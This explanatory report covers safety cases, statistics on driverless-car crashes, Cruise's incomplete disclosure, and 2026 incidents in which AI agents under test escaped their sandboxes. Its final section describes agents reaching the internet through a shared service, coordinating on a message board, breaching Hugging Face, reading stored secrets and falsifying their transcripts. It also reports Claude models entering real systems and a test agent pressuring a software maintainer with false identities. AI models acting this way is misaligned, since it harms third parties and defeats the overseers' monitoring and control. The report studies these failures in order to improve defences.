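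### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wrote that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

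The usual example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. It missed serious dangers, and the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years.

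The pedestrian detector's developer faces similar temptations. If the detector misses 3% of pedestrians at dusk, the developer can restrict the top claim to full daylight, and the case will again look complete. The restriction is legitimate if the car will not operate at dusk, but if it appears only in the manual, the car is as dangerous as before. Chen and colleagues also note that engineers sometimes draw the argument after making the decisions it is supposed to justify.

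Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method intended to address Leveson's criticism within the case itself. The people writing the case must look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and either refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. They may stop when they can think of no credible new information that would overturn the conclusion.

The method also restricts the steps an argument can take. According to Chen and colleagues, a developer can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate it from other figures, or support it directly with evidence. A side claim explains why each step is valid. If the developer divides "the detector finds pedestrians" into "by day" and "by night", the side claim is that these cover all the conditions in which the car will drive. A reviewer can enter dusk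 as a defeater, which the developer must answer. An argument from an AI agent's test results needs a side claim that the agent behaves the same way outside tests.

This is a good reply to Leveson on the form of the argument, but the same people may still decide which doubts are credible. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the driverless-car company Wayve, accept that confirmation bias and the handling of defeaters remain problems. They propose a checklist covering people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and surroundings at each phase of development. It would make forgotten topics easier to notice, but a biased author could still fill in every box. Independent reviewers who get credit for finding faults would probably do more to counter bias.

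There is little direct evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners to examine seven claimed benefits. Practitioners' experience is useful, but it can't show how many accidents would have happened without assurance cases.

The North Sea might be the best place to look for an effect of safety cases on accidents. Britain began to require them for offshore installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But it also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, and operators improved their equipment. Even a clear fall in accidents afterwards couldn't show how much the safety cases had contributed.

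## What has deployment on public roads shown about testing driverless cars?

Deaths are too rare to measure by test driving, so a developer can complete a safety case for a driverless car without knowing how often the car will kill someone. If a fleet causes r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a death, its developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

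Kalra and Paddock, in a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation, asked whether test driving could show that driverless cars are safe. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that it does no worse, a fleet would need to drive

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years.

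The required distance has hardly changed since. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 273 million miles. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). That would raise the distance to 303 million miles, but first quarters tend to have lower rates than whole years.

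Even 273 million miles would only show that the fleet is no worse than average. One death during those miles would raise the required distance to about 431 million miles. A fleet with a death rate 20% below average would need roughly 6 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving that it is better. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but developers update it often.

Less serious crashes are common enough to study much sooner than fatal ones. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. About 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would therefore be enough to show a lower rate. Developers have to release their cars with some evidence about less serious crashes and very little about deaths, so public use becomes part of the test.

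### Releasing a car in stages

Developers can limit the danger by giving the software more responsibility in steps:

| Stage | What the software does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Plans each manoeuvre while a person drives | It detects what the driver reacts to, and engineers can explain where its plans differ |
| Safety driver | Drives, with a trained person ready to take over | Simulated replays show that the car would rarely have crashed without the person's help |
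| Small driverless area | Drives alone on familiar streets, in limited weather and at limited speeds | Its injury crash rate is below the local human rate |
| Expansion | Drives in new cities, at higher speeds or in worse weather | The same results in each new setting |

Each stage of road testing can give misleading results. In silent running, the software makes decisions while a human drives. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, the recording can't show how the car behind would have responded. A safety driver prevents some of the crashes that engineers want to count, and may also stop paying attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

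Tests on a closed track can rule out poor systems before they reach public roads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A system that passed such tests would still need testing on public roads, because a track has few of the surprises of a city.

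US federal law doesn't require these stages. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary oversight programme called AV STEP, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later, the agency let Zoox deploy a robotaxi that doesn't meet several federal standards, including those on brakes and rear visibility. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that NHTSA can issue broader operating permissions as Zoox's technology matures. Zoox also needs permission from each state, and California requires several permits.

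### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
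|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The counts and intervals follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences, on the assumption that the human rates are exact.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates human crash rates from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. It excludes freeways, where it has driven little, and weights the human rates toward the districts where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in its Phoenix benchmark.

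The largest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Rear-end crashes fell less, from an expected 169 to 88. In most of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all companies between 2021 and 2024. Driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Sudden braking by a driverless car could cause the vehicle behind to hit it, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

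Waymo's own researchers wrote the comparison. The methods come from three papers in peer-reviewed journals, but the latest covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. Anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found fewer crashes. It compared driverless cars' federal crash reports with police records of human crashes. According to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report in almost 50 million driverless miles, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

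The results varied by city. Collision Repair Mag gives reductions of 76% for Phoenix, 71% for Los Angeles and only 35% for San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% above that of human drivers. The Austin figure means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a much larger reduction, 90%, for injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and outcomes, and most police-reported crashes injure nobody, so the 90% reduction does not apply to crashes in general.

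### Is the human benchmark fair?

The police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate that Waymo uses to adjust the human injury rate upwards. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

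Driverless cars also often travel empty between passengers, so there are fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes were empty. Someone was injured in 28% of the crashes involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell as much as crashes with injuries. The airbag result is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less, but the reduction in injuries might be smaller if every car carried a passenger.

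Critics also object that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Insurance data partly address the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison, but Waymo says there are no adequate public data for it.

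Waymo can't adjust its results for the time of day, and none of its five areas gets much snow. It also combines results from every version of its software, so a recent version could drive worse without changing the total much.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in death rates. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 273 million in the earlier calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't a fair benchmark for a city taxi.

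IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate its competitors' crash rates.

### Failures that crash rates miss

US drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. None of the incidents in Austin had caused a collision by January 2026 (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*), so they had no effect on the crash rates.

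NHTSA began investigating in October 2025. Waymo said it had installed corrected software by 17 November, and in December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars. In a recall for a software defect, the company notifies NHTSA and can send the cars an update instead of bringing them to a garage, so Waymo could finish the repair before it filed the recall.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one from 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent Waymo's remote staff the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.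 Better driving software alone might not have prevented this violation, since the car had stopped correctly before it received the wrong answer. Testing a driverless car therefore has to include testing the remote staff who assist it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

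Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if they became less frequent. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 20 school buses in three school months before the repair and 30 in the seven school months after it. The monthly average would have fallen from 6.7 to 4.3, even though 30 of the 50 incidents came after the repair. Outsiders can't repeat this calculation with the real numbers because the total is withheld from the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

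Waymo could have tested the repair quickly, because its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to its chief safety officer. If one encounter in 1,000 led to a violation before the repair, 3,000 consecutive encounters without one would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. The fleet could have that many encounters in a week or two, but someone would need to check every one. In Austin, the school district used its cameras to check encounters.

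A crash rate also doesn't show when many cars fail at once. When a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic. Cars that share software can all stop for the same reason, whereas one confused human driver may block a single lane. *Green Lights And Red Flags* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Some cars had driven into emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances. Crash statistics would not include the death of a patient whose ambulance arrived late.

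Crash counts don't show whether the car drove well. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and estimated from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo appears to have assumed that the human would also have been travelling at 17 mph, but a careful driver might have slowed down earlier because children were nearby. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

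### What Cruise didn't tell regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injured her.

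Cruise met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that the company had shown it the video only up to the first stop and hadn't mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had let it "speak for itself" instead of pointing out what happened. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

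The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to correct the software. In 2024, it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties were small for a company backed by General Motors, and losing the permits did Cruise much more harm. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

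If the DMV could have downloaded the recording itself, it wouldn't have depended on Cruise's presentation or internet connection. Officials could have seen the dragging on 3 October, ten days earlier than they did, and stopped the other cars running the same software until Cruise corrected it. A tamper-evident log would not have been enough, because nobody had altered the recording. Access to the data couldn't have prevented the crash, and the DMV would have needed staff who could interpret the data.

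### Crash reports and the new UN rules

Cruise filed its false report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers many crashes too minor for a police report. These reports remain the main source of national data, and Jang's copy of them runs to August 2026.

Companies write the crash accounts, which often leave things out. Jang found that among crashes for which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, at least 46% of the accounts didn't mention the police. Among crashes in which airbags deployed, at least 18% of the accounts didn't mention the airbags. The companies reported these facts in other boxes on the same form, so they weren't hiding them, but anyone who relied on the account would miss them.

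The wording can also affect who seems to have hit whom. Jang used a language model to classify the accounts. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, according to the recorded points of contact, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang concludes that the model's classifications reflected the companies' framing, even though its instructions were to use only the geometry of the contact.

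Companies fill in the crash reports differently. For a driverless trip, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" for 2021–2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. The order also doesn't provide the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, and because it covers only crashes, it would miss a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

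A UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. It requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing safety and to show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, including through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a car must also drive at least as well as a competent human, which is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark.

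After release, manufacturers must monitor how their cars perform and report the results. The cars must also store safety-relevant data for oversight. If authorities can get that data directly, they can check a company's account of a crash like Cruise's. Monitoring could also reveal illegal manoeuvres that cause no crash, but only if companies look for and report them.

The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. A UN official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. WAM reported a wait of about a month, but the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation, which fits the January date better.

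The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, under which countries don't have to accept each other's approvals. Each country must also put the rules into its own law before they bind manufacturers there. NHTSA is still gathering evidence for a US performance standard through a three-year project it announced in July 2026.

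## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about the safeguards?

Companies must report driverless-car crashes to NHTSA, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that there is no common international record of failures by AI agents. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from the companies involved. The most detailed accounts concern July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

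### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents could get software packages only through a shared internal service. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on how agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

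| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the shared service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
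| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alarm, about OpenAI's own systems, leads staff to start stopping the tests |
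| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack first. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

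Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest apparently ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

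Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

The two reports give different reasons why hundreds of agents attacked another company. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack was therefore partly an attempt to get around a safeguard that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't implemented.

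### Which safeguards failed

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the shared service did. That service also contained flaws that nobody had known about, and many test runs used the same login. Isolation therefore depended on one piece of software that all the agents could reach.

OpenAI had switched off other protections to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, without OpenAI's standard product instructions, and without a second model to review risky actions. In later preliminary experiments, the product software and instructions cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and already knew which behaviour to look for. The results suggest that a customer's agent would be much less likely to attack such systems, but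 they don't show how well the protections would work against hundreds of cooperating agents.

METR reports that the test's written instructions limited the agents to one specified weakness and said that any other approach would fail. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. This is good evidence for enforcing limits in ordinary software, as with the invoice agent's payment limit, instead of relying on the model to follow them.

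OpenAI's alarms worked better than its response to them. Staff first noticed forbidden internet access about 46 days before agents entered Hugging Face, and the alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the entry. After the shared service failed in early July, staff found that agents controlled it. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the importance of the message board, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

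Stopping the agents was also slow. On 19 July, the alarm came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of the computer running their software environment. OpenAI now wants its monitors that check written reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under these limits, the tests on 19 July would have stopped by 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

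OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because these agents' reasoning was often explicit about cheating, although other models' reasoning may reveal less. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, and staff had already let a test continue after an alarm in June.

### Who kept the records

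Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, which also helped identify the attacker, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of OpenAI's shared service appeared in its own investigation.

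Independent records matter because some of the agents tampered with theirs. METR found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases it found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The two reports may be describing different logs, but an investigator would still be unwise to rely on transcripts alone.

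METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's response were outside the scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. Because the transcripts were so long, METR left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR warns that it could not rule out deception by that model.

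A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents. The objection is reasonable, but even this limited inquiry gave the public an explanation of the attack that differed from OpenAI's.

### Other incidents

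Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models reached the internet from, or while working with, another company's test environment. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, they acted on the mistaken assumption that they were still in a simulation. Clearer instructions to stay within the simulation would therefore have helped little, but blocking network access would have worked whatever the models assumed.

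The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, but Anthropic didn't start looking for them until 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, found all three cases by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusions, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

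Much less has been confirmed about an agent's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) says Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. The article is an opinion piece by a security company executive, so the figure needs confirmation from an official source.

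In an October incident, OpenCode, which offers a hosted service for coding agents, told some customers that the keys they used to pay for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had been exposed. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises a sponsored article on BleepingComputer, reports that this affected 1.4% of users. Some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Nothing in the report suggests that an agent exceeded its instructions. The incident shows the more familiar danger that a service holding keys for many agents exposes all the keys' owners to theft.

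| Incident | Failed safeguard | Time to detection | Time until the affected party was told | Independent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Isolation; response to earlier alarms | About 2 days for Hugging Face; 9 for OpenAI | 9 days | Yes, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests | Isolation of the test environment | 85–114 days for the earliest case | 88–117 days | Unclear; two organisations noticed nothing |
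| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | 84 days, according to Parnes | Unclear |
| OpenCode | Protection of stored keys | Unclear | Unclear | Charges to customers' accounts |

The ranges for Anthropic allow for any date in April. Hugging Face's detection time is the time until it cut off access, so the company may have noticed earlier.

In the two cases with usable dates, most of the delay came before the developer knew there was anything to report. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest intrusion, then about three days to tell the organisations. If it had told them immediately, they would still have waited at least 85 days. A legal deadline for notification would therefore have made little difference unless Anthropic also had to review its test records regularly.

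### The ten US practices

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during agent training and testing. The table summarises them, based on the agencies' document and the National Law Review's account. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight, since the practices didn't exist in July.

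| Practice | Main advice | Likely effect on the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents minimum access, use separate infrastructure for each run, and limit messages between agents | Could have prevented the message board and the route out |
| 2. Staff readiness | Set severity levels, hold drills, and have senior management accept the risk | A clear rule might have stopped the test on 27 June |
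| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the computers and the network; plant decoys to reveal escaped agents | Earlier warning of internet access |
| 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from logs and monitors, and attack the monitors in tests | Fewer false entries in transcripts |
| 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, and check whether similar agents were involved | Staff might have grasped the scale of the messaging in June |
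| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and cancel credentials | Could have ended the activity weeks earlier |
| 7. Recovery | Test the repaired controls before restarting | Some, if testers had looked for new routes |
| 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agents entered, and share timelines | Little, since OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of its own alarm |
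| 9. Government | Meet legal duties, and volunteer information on incidents and near-misses | Officials could have warned other developers in May or June |
| 10. The public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate | Anthropic might have started its review sooner |

For recovery, the agencies suggest replaying the original incident to check that the new controls would catch it. This probably wouldn't have been enough in July. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt service failed, so the repair appeared to work. Two days later, agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI would have needed people or models to search for new routes before it resumed testing to find that flaw first. The agencies recommend such a search in their advice on technical controls.

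The controls the agencies advise include limiting network access to an approved list, which would probably have prevented the Anthropic incidents too. Regular monitoring would have revealed them sooner. For OpenCode's customers, the most useful practice is early notification. According to the article that Lebanon 24 summarises, only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who must request this may not know about the leak. A low spending limit on each key would also have capped the loss, even if nobody noticed the leak. Too little is known about the Medicare case to say what would have prevented it, but reporting to affected parties is the relevant practice for the 84-day delay.

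### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator. These limits may define the task or protect human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident but didn't.

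Suppose the invoice agent can't pay a supplier through the normal account, so it finds a manager's password and uses it to make the payment. This is a control incident if it is serious enough. If the agent makes the same payment, with the same loss to the firm, because a fraudster hid an instruction in the invoice, the agencies treat the action as instructed and prompt injection as its primary cause.

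The Hugging Face agents are harder to classify because some of them followed assignments from other agents. They fit the definition, since those other agents were neither OpenAI's staff nor outside attackers. But if an attacker had posted even one false assignment on the board, investigators would have had to work out which later actions it had caused.

Parnes argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. As co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells security services, he has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need more protection. His objection still has some merit, because seven of the ten practices concern what developers do inside their own organisations, and the other three depend on a developer discovering the incident and choosing to report it. The two organisations that hadn't noticed Claude's intrusion could not respond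 until Anthropic told them.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, however, quotes CISA as saying that the agencies' guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Developers of such agents are best placed to stop an incident before it reaches anyone else, as OpenAI could have done in June. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its general incident guide to cover attacks on AI systems, and possibly misuse and malfunction.

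The repair also depends on the cause. Investigators need to find the injected text and whoever wrote it after a prompt injection, but if the agent took an action nobody told it to take, they need to examine its training and task. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their tasks, and blocking a malicious sender wouldn't correct that.

In the article summarised by Lebanon 24, a security expert from BeyondTrust, which also sells security products, objects that the distinction is hard to apply because an agent's intent is often unknown when an incident occurs. At that point, investigators have only the agent's identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. This is a fair criticism of using the definition to decide how to respond in the first hour. The company should stop the agent and cancel its keys in either case, and can classify the incident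 later. But a company could also misuse the distinction by blaming an unknown attacker and treating the incident as outside the guidance. Giving outsiders access to the records would make such a claim easier to check.

### How common are these incidents?

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems, according to Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. In July tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. In one of these, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm in any of the runs.

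The two rates measure different things. The UK institute deliberately allowed internet access and counted unauthorised actions that didn't involve a break-in. Anthropic's rate covers runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. Both rates come from tests of hacking ability, and the UK institute had also disabled some safeguards, so neither rate applies to an agent that pays invoices.

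OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so most never joined the message board. But a failure rate per agent would be misleading, because the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. Agents can fail together, like driverless cars that all stop in the same power failure, so the number of agents involved is a poor measure of how often such failures start.

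Public accounts also leave out incidents that nobody looked for. Anthropic found its three incidents only after a competitor's disclosure prompted a search, and other companies may have similar cases in records they haven't reviewed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every such incident and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

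Ordinary business use is even harder to measure. BeyondTrust's research, as summarised by Lebanon 24, counted about 1.28 million commands requested by coding agents over four weeks, in response to roughly 132,000 user requests. That is nearly ten commands per request, but the summary doesn't report how many went beyond what the user wanted. To calculate a breach rate, a firm would have to record the number of tasks and every breach of an agent's limits, including blocked attempts.
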